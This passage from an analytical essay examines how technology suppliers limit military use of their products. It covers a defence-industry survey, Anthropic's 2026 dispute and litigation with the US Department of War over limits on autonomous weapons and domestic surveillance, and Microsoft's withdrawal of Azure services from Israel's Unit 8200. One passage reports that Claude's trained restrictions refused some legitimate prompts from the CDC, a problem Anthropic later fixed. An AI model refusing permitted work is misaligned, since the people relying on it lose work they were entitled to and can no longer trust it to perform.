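In the survey, 76% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that their company trusted the Defense Department to use AI ethically, including 64.54% who agreed or strongly agreed. About 8% disagreed to any degree. Fewer respondents, 65%, at least somewhat agreed that they were comfortable with the department using their own product for lethal purposes, and 11% disagreed.

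No interviewee called the ethics of military AI an absolute "deal breaker". Contract terms worried them more, and one said that giving the government unlimited rights to the firm's intellectual property "would absolutely be a deal breaker". Still, several interviewees from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use, even under human control. An interviewee from a large firm was happy to sell the military the equivalent of cars but would probably not build it tanks, a position close to Google's in 2026. Ethics would therefore not stop these firms from working with the Pentagon altogether, but they might refuse some projects.

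These answers probably overstate how willing the industry is. Seven in ten of the invited firms did not complete the survey, and a firm that objects to military work has little reason to answer questions about defence contracts. About 77% of participating firms had already performed a contract for the department, and a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from it. Bowne told participants that he worked for the department, which may have made some of them more polite. He also surveyed executives, whereas the objections at Google came mainly from employees. Executives can say in a survey that their firm trusts the Pentagon without having to defend a particular contract to angry staff.

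Bowne warns that his results describe only his sample, but he concludes that ethical concerns are unlikely to limit the Pentagon's access to commercial technology very much. Maven's history supports his conclusion. The Pentagon needs only one willing firm that can do the work. If five capable firms each had a 50% chance of refusing a project and decided independently, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time.

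Real firms influence each other's decisions. If the 2018 protest at Google had spread to its competitors, the Pentagon might have struggled to replace the company. But in 2026, each company that accepted the Pentagon's terms made it harder for the next one to refuse.

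## Anthropic and the US Department of War: setting limits for a customer already served

Google left Project Maven before the Pentagon had come to depend on its work. In early 2026, Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies. It wanted to continue, but asked to keep two limits on how the agencies used them. A supplier whose product is in daily use should have more leverage than one that leaves early, so the dispute is a good test of what contract terms can achieve.

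The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to three appeal judges whose order is reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, most of which is undisputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products.

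The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. Its security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it to support Top Secret work. Anthropic's July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years. Anthropic's limits on military use were in force throughout, and officials did not describe them as a security risk until the two sides came into dispute over them.

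### Limits without a view of the customer

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and fires without a person's approval.

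These limits still allowed most military work. An officer could use Claude to sort intercepted messages, plan a raid or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to strike. The policy barred mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the day before the final deadline that the department had no interest in either forbidden use. If that was true, the limits would have changed little in the short run, and the two sides were arguing mainly about who had the authority to set them.

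Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes interrupt it, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had weaker safeguards in the second layer. They gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguards could not intervene.

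After Anthropic handed a finished model to the department or a main contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself, so to update it Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone can use it. Anthropic could see more on its own servers, where it had been able to count how many exchanges with Claude came from companies it accused of copying the model.

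A company in that position learns about a breach only if somebody tells it. The court record has one example of how this might happen. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor that supports the Pentagon's operations about the use of Claude. The record does not show which operation it was or whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or the model's competence. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that he had no objection to it. The government still used the question as part of its case that Anthropic could not be trusted.

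A clause the supplier can't police may still have some effect. Military lawyers read contracts, officers may hesitate to order something a contract forbids, and an official who objects to an order can point to the clause. The Pentagon was determined to remove the two limits, which suggests it thought they might one day constrain it, although it may also have wanted to avoid setting a precedent that any supplier could use. But the effect depends entirely on people inside the department, so in the simple model of refusal, v (the share of harm prevented by staying) was probably small here.

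To show in the lawsuit that it could not sabotage the military, Anthropic had to prove that it had no control over Claude after delivery. The same evidence weakens any claim that Anthropic's presence would have kept the military within the limits.

### From a contract term to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. For three months from 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

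Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that legislators never considered when they wrote the existing rules. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

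Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

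With these two threats, Hegseth was telling Anthropic that it could neither keep supplying the department on its own terms nor count on leaving without a conflict. It is hard to believe both threats at once, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to give the department the access it wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

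President Trump answered at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

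The formal designation came on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo that Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, had written the day before. In it, he warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two courts

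In American procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone will tamper with a product before or after it reaches a government system. For example, a hostile intelligence service might hide malicious code in a router. Officials who find such a risk can exclude the supplier without the hearings that normally precede a ban on government contracts. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, which had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the two laws grant different powers.

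| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts covered | sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Court | federal district court, San Francisco | federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |

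In March, Lin suspended the first designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth, and in August she ruled against them. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting bad code, and that arguing openly about contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary in that sense. The government had also dropped much of its original case. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the danger of a corrupted update, which exists with many software suppliers. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

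Lin found procedural failures as well. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. She concluded that Hegseth and Trump were retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, because they had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology as they announced the punishment. She also found that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

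Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also repeatedly noted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier. Her ruling protected Anthropic from a punishment that went far beyond losing a customer, but gave it no right to keep the department as one.

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental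 black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

Katsas and Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's September decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision puts most weight on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, a layer of protection that Lin's finding about the contract leaves aside. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the majority's view, the refusals and the executive's question about an overseas operation gave the department good reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

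The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on a classified network, but the training it had already given a model could still make the model refuse requests there. The published parts of the record contain no instance of Claude Gov refusing a military order because of the two disputed limits.

The majority also read the second statute, Section 4713, more broadly than Lin had read the first. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority held that neither word requires a bad motive, since "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to grant. Under this reading, an openly declared restriction can count as a supply chain risk. The majority rejected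 the First Amendment claim because it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's wording and history that Congress had aimed it at nefarious actors who use deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that officials could use the same reasoning to pressure any vendor over its licence terms. That seems a fair reading of the precedent, though the law still requires the secretary to decide that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures would not work.

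The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ and partly because Lin was also judging the boycott and the government-wide ban, which the appeals court was not. But they also disagreed on a factual question, whether officials punished Anthropic for its speech or for its refusal to sign.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts and from the work its contractors do for it, but it may not stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies don't have to obey Trump's ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive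 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified systems for all lawful purposes, and nobody has reported that its contract contains limits like Anthropic's. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. Google followed in April.

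OpenAI said its contract kept the substance of Anthropic's limits. The extracts it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, with some restrictions. One restriction is that the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism from its users and staff, OpenAI announced on 2 March that it and the department had added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed announcement of the original contract had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

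The clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets. Because the clause refers to the department's own policy, the department could loosen the limit by rewriting the directive, unless the contract fixes the version that applies. The surveillance clause is firmer because it forbids a specific use, although the word "intentional" leaves room for argument about Americans whose data an agency collects by accident.

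OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards in place, and that employees with security clearances would be involved. If this works as described, OpenAI could detect some violations that Anthropic could not have seen. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" mostly "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, and outsiders can't tell how much of his criticism is justified without access to the full contract.

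Altman told employees at a meeting on 3 March that OpenAI does not get to make operational decisions, and that staff who approved of one military action and opposed another would have no say in either. Amodei had written something similar the week before, accepting that the department makes military decisions. The two companies differed over whether a supplier may rule out a whole category of use in advance, even when the law allows that use.

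Anthropic's public refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms a little. Without it, fewer people would have examined the first version of OpenAI's contract, and the surveillance clause might never have been added or published. Dozens of people who work on AI, including employees of OpenAI and Google, also supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but their employers signed anyway. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had no equivalent American model to turn to.

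### Claude at war, and the cost of refusing

American forces used Claude in combat despite the dispute. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used it, through Palantir's software, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Journal later reported that US Central Command used Claude during the first strikes on Iran, which began within a day of Trump's order. The uses reportedly included assessing intelligence, identifying targets and simulating battles.

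As far as anyone has shown, neither operation violated the two limits. People approved the strikes, and the targets of the surveillance were foreign. So even if Anthropic had won every point in the negotiation, its limits would not have restrained the American military in Venezuela or Iran. They would have applied to possible future weapons and to domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon's continued use of Claude also shows that a large customer can't replace a model immediately. Two days after the formal designation, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies with less at stake moved faster, and several cut off access within days.

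Anthropic's losses are hard to measure. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic gave that figure only as a forecast. It expected that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction prevented much of this for five months.

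Anthropic suffered some damage before Lin intervened. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed the company had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in force by then.

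For other suppliers, the threat matters as much as the eventual loss. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $5 billion from everyone else. If refusing a contract term puts only the Pentagon's business at risk, the company could lose about 2% of its revenue. If its other customers may also have to choose between it and the military, and a fifth of them would leave, it could lose a further $1 billion. A company could reasonably accept the first risk on principle but decide it can't justify the second to its employees and investors. Hegseth's boycott was unlawful, as the government conceded, but it was in force for almost four weeks. A supplier facing the next ultimatum can't be sure a court will act as quickly.

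Lin also noted that accepting the terms might not have saved Anthropic. The government argued in court that, whatever the contract allowed, the company could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views. If officials sincerely believed this, signing on 27 February would not have removed the risk.

### The argument over "all lawful uses"

Soldiers need to know that their equipment will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

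This argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve uses one at a time. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them to get an exception to one of the limits. That requirement would be absurd if a missile were minutes away. Anthropic was apparently offering flexibility, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, an exception that requires a phone call gives a private company more power over a particular operation than a fixed rule does.

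A fixed rule creates much less uncertainty, because the buyer knows about it before signing and can use another product for the forbidden task. Manufacturers often state what their equipment can't safely do, and air forces don't treat an aircraft's tested limits as the maker's attempt to take command. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning of this kind. Its limit on surveillance was less so, because better technology would not remove the objection. A model that could monitor every American without error would be more dangerous to civil liberties than one that made mistakes.

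Luckey argues that in a democracy elected officials should make these decisions, and his argument applies to limits on lawful use as much as to the choice of customers. If the public wants the army to have autonomous weapons, it is not obvious why Amodei's view of them should prevail. But Anthropic was not imposing that view on the army, since it offered to leave and other companies were ready to supply what Anthropic would not.

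The main objection to "all lawful uses" is that the law covers too little of what AI makes possible. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers, and they have argued that the ruling doesn't cover such purchases. A human analyst could study only a few people this way, but a model that combined this data with social media posts and financial records could profile almost everyone, and each step might be lawful.

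The clause also leaves the customer to judge its own conduct, often in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under an interpretation of the law that a secret court had approved. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier bound by "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual grounds to object during those years, even if it had known about the programme.

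International law also has no treaty that specifically bans autonomous weapons, although its general rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants apply to every weapon. Much therefore depends on department policy, which a new secretary can change without congressional approval.

Legislation would address these gaps better than a contract. It would bind every supplier and agency, so an army could not escape it by changing vendors, and voters could reverse it. Until Congress acts, a contractual limit is one of the few restraints available, but it protects people only from the misuse of one company's product. Because the law lags, a supplier has good reason to want limits, but it still lacks a way to keep them in place when the customer can go elsewhere.

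### How a buyer makes a supplier replaceable

A military that fears a vendor's veto can protect itself without a lawsuit by not depending on any one vendor. American law already encourages this for weapons. Since 2019, it has required major new defence programmes to use modular designs where practicable, so that the Pentagon can replace one company's component without rebuilding the whole system.

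The same approach works for AI models. Software can send its requests through a standard interface, which lets an administrator replace one model with another. On the Pentagon's chatbot portal, staff could already switch between Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT if one supplier demanded a limit the department disliked.

A supplier has less leverage over a military if it must keep serving until a replacement is ready, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is worth 10 units a month to a military, and its replacement would be 90% as good but take six months to install. If the supplier could withdraw the model immediately, the military would lose 60 units during the changeover and 1 unit a month after that. If the supplier had to keep serving during the changeover, the military would lose only the 1 unit a month afterward. A military that already runs a second model would avoid the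 60-unit loss either way.

Hegseth's six-month transition period had roughly this effect. Even without that period, Anthropic had little leverage, because it could not switch off a deployed model and had volunteered to help with the transition. Its only real threat was to withhold future models.

Replacing one model with another takes more work than the design suggests. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to rewrite prompts and repeat safety tests, and users have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Trade associations told Lin's court that the measures against Anthropic had disrupted their members' work and forced some to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Each contractor that had built Claude deeply into its software made the Pentagon slightly more dependent on Anthropic, whether or not the department intended it.

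Modular design also can't supply a capability that only one company has. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. News outlets reported at about the same time that the National Security Agency, part of the department that had banned the company, had begun using Mythos. The government's interest in this unmatched model did more for its relations with Anthropic than two years of reliable service had. To use that lead as leverage, Anthropic would have to be willing to withhold the model from a government that had already threatened to use the law to take its products.

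## Microsoft and the Israeli military: withdrawing service after misuse is reported

Microsoft had to decide what to do about a breach, whereas nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke Anthropic's two limits. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defence, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was using them to store the phone calls of millions of Palestinians. It was the first major American technology company to openly impose sanctions on Israel over the war, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Israel passes the democracy tests that a seller like Helsing might apply, so a rule about regime type would not have prevented the original sale.

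### What Unit 8200 stored on Azure

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes what followed. +972 Magazine published the article as part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The reporters spoke to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

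By their account, Microsoft engineers worked with the unit daily to build a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure, the unit began to store the calls of millions of people, and sources said its goal was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

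Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good reason, it searched the archive for an excuse. An archive of everyone's calls lets officers choose the person first and look for evidence afterwards.

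Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. Microsoft said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians. According to the leaked documents, however, the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. One intelligence source thought managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so it had little commercial reason to ask what the data was for.

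### Why Microsoft learned of the use from journalists

After protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) had already announced on 15 May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the firm or release its report. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

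A review that finds no misuse is reassuring only if it would probably have detected any that occurred. As an invented example, suppose the chance of misuse was 30% before the review, and the review had a 20% chance of detecting it. Finding nothing would lower the chance of misuse only to about 26%. If the review had an 80% chance of detecting misuse, finding nothing would lower it to about 8%.

The Guardian published its article about the calls on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, to be carried out by the law firm Covington & Burling. In less than six weeks the review found evidence supporting parts of the article, although nobody opened the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.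 The May review had also relied on Microsoft's staff and documents. The main difference was probably that in August the reviewers had precise allegations to check. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get under its privacy commitments.

A cloud provider measures usage for billing, so it knows roughly how many terabytes a customer stores, in which data centre, and which AI services the customer runs. Its staff also see support requests and the systems they help to design. But the provider can't tell from this information whether the stored files are intercepted phone calls, lecture recordings or office backups, or whose words the customer is translating.

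Anthropic had no technical way to read what the Pentagon asked Claude, whereas Smith described Microsoft's limit on reading customers' files as a promise to them. That promise is usually a good one, because hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties keep files in the cloud, and a provider that searched all those files for misuse would itself be conducting mass surveillance.

But a supplier can keep the promise and still ask an intelligence agency, before signing, what it wants to store, about whom, and under what legal authority. Human Rights Watch argues in *Palestine* (2025) that years of reporting by rights groups, the United Nations and the media had given Microsoft ample reason to examine its business with Israeli authorities more closely.

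### What Microsoft cut and what it kept supplying

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services to a unit" within the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the services or the unit, but the press identified the unit as Unit 8200.

Press accounts of the announcement made stronger claims than Smith did. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that a company review had determined its products were helping with mass surveillance of Palestinians. Smith said the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The table compares the main claims in the press with Microsoft's public statements.

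| Press reports | Microsoft's public position |
|---|---|
| The military kept thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands | Confirms that the ministry used Azure storage there, but gives no amount |
| Unit 8200 stored and analysed the calls of millions of Palestinians | Confirms that the ministry used AI services, but does not describe the data |
| The unit had its own segregated area of Azure | Says it offers specific protections to many customers |
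| Nadella supported the surveillance project | Denies it |
| Officers used the archive to plan airstrikes | Has not confirmed it, and said in May 2025 that it had no evidence of such harm |

Microsoft was more direct in private than in public. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, citing the Guardian, says Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. In public, Smith said only that Microsoft was taking steps to ensure compliance with those terms.

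Microsoft continued most of its business with the ministry. Its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, and helps protect Israel's national networks. Microsoft had given the same list in May 2025, before it cut off any services. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of Microsoft workers, welcomed the decision but said the company had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

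No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to cut the services or to have punished it for doing so, and Smith told staff that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. But it was under pressure from employees and investors. Employees had disrupted Nadella's speech at its annual conference and later entered its headquarters to protest, and Microsoft had fired at least five protesters. In July, 60 investors had asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. Their shares were worth $80 million, a tiny part of the company, so bad publicity and staff unrest probably mattered more.

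### Where the calls went

The unit had probably moved its archive elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, summarising the Guardian's reporting, says the unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Dutch data centre and hastily moved it after the August article. Sources named Amazon Web Services as the likely destination. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment. Microsoft later cited press reports of a planned move to a competitor but added no evidence of its own.

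Microsoft cut off service seven weeks after the article appeared. Copying 8,000 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes a little over a week, so a well-equipped customer has time to move its data elsewhere while the supplier investigates. The supplier can prevent this by suspending the account before it investigates, but that would punish customers who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

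Israeli military officials told Israeli media that Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities", according to Berger (2025) in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access* reports that the Defence Ministry said it had acted "through all required methods" to prevent any harm.

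Officials had a reason to say this, since admitting damage would encourage other suppliers to withdraw service too. Israeli newspapers were less confident. Globes warned that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's large-scale processing and AI analysis tools. According to the article, moving to another provider would take time and might temporarily make the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza less efficient, but was unlikely to seriously disrupt intelligence gathering.

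These were predictions made within about a day of the announcement, not measurements. They fit what Microsoft controlled, which was storage and analysis. Unit 8200 was intercepting calls before it used Azure and did not need Microsoft's permission to continue. The cut-off may therefore have slowed the surveillance, but it probably did not stop it.

The chance that the customer would find a replacement, r in the simple model of refusal, was close to 1. The unit may not even have needed another cloud company. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft, although others said that military servers alone could not hold that much data.

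Berger thinks the episode still matters because it shows that a private company can switch off part of a state surveillance programme. Technology companies can act as "surveillance intermediaries", a term he takes from Rozenshtein, by limiting what security agencies do. He considers this especially important in wartime, when courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the government. But he warns that agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. If they do, each withdrawal will leave companies with less power to limit surveillance by withdrawing service.

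The hurried transfer also led to a legal dispute in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to the country's data protection regulator (The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing*, 2025). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) describes a complaint citing Microsoft employees who alleged that the company helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. Microsoft disputes the allegations, saying that customers control their own data and that a customer moved data in August, according to a news summary (Particle News' *Irish regulator assessing complaints over Microsoft's role in Israeli surveillance*). The regulator said it was assessing the matter (AFP's *Microsoft faces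 complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data*, 2025).

Even if Microsoft did nothing improper, its reply shows a weakness in how it investigates. A provider that won't look at a customer's files, and lets the customer remove them during an inquiry, may never find out what they contained.

A newer complaint concerns different data. On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Microsoft's data centre in Middenmeer. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) says they submitted a whistleblower's documents, which reportedly link data at the centre to a smartphone app that the Israeli government operates and Palestinians use. The regulator has not ruled on the claim. If the claim is correct, Microsoft was still processing Palestinians' personal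 data for Israel after disabling the services linked to the phone calls.

### The policy changes of June 2026

Microsoft published the outcome of its review in June 2026, with Covington's factual findings unchanged since September. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it would strengthen its checks before signing contracts related to national security. The checks are not limited to Israel.

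Microsoft also plans to review existing work when circumstances change, for example when a project grows or a conflict breaks out. Its human rights team is reconsidering which events should trigger a review and how staff should raise concerns with the right experts. Such reviews could have helped with Unit 8200. The war in Gaza began almost two years after Sariel met Nadella, so a contract that seemed acceptable in 2021 could look very different by 2024.

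Microsoft also says it will clarify how employees outside the United States who hold security clearances should handle clearance rules in their work. It does not explain what prompted this change, but a clearance can forbid an employee from telling headquarters what a government project is for. That would help explain how staff in Israel could have understood the storage project while executives in the United States said they knew nothing about it.

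In autumn 2025, Microsoft opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology, anonymously if they wish. Microsoft says it will include the channel in company-wide training in its 2027 fiscal year. The channel draws on what employees already know, without requiring anyone to read customers' files. It depends on employees trusting Microsoft's promise not to retaliate, which may be difficult for those who saw colleagues lose their jobs after protesting.

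The pre-contract checks may be the most useful change, since a supplier has the most bargaining power before it signs. But in the summary, Microsoft gives no criteria for rejecting a contract, does not commit to reporting how many it rejects, and does not mention new technical monitoring. If an agency gives a false account of what it plans to store, Microsoft may again have to learn the truth from a journalist or a whistleblower.

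### Project Nimbus and the right to withdraw

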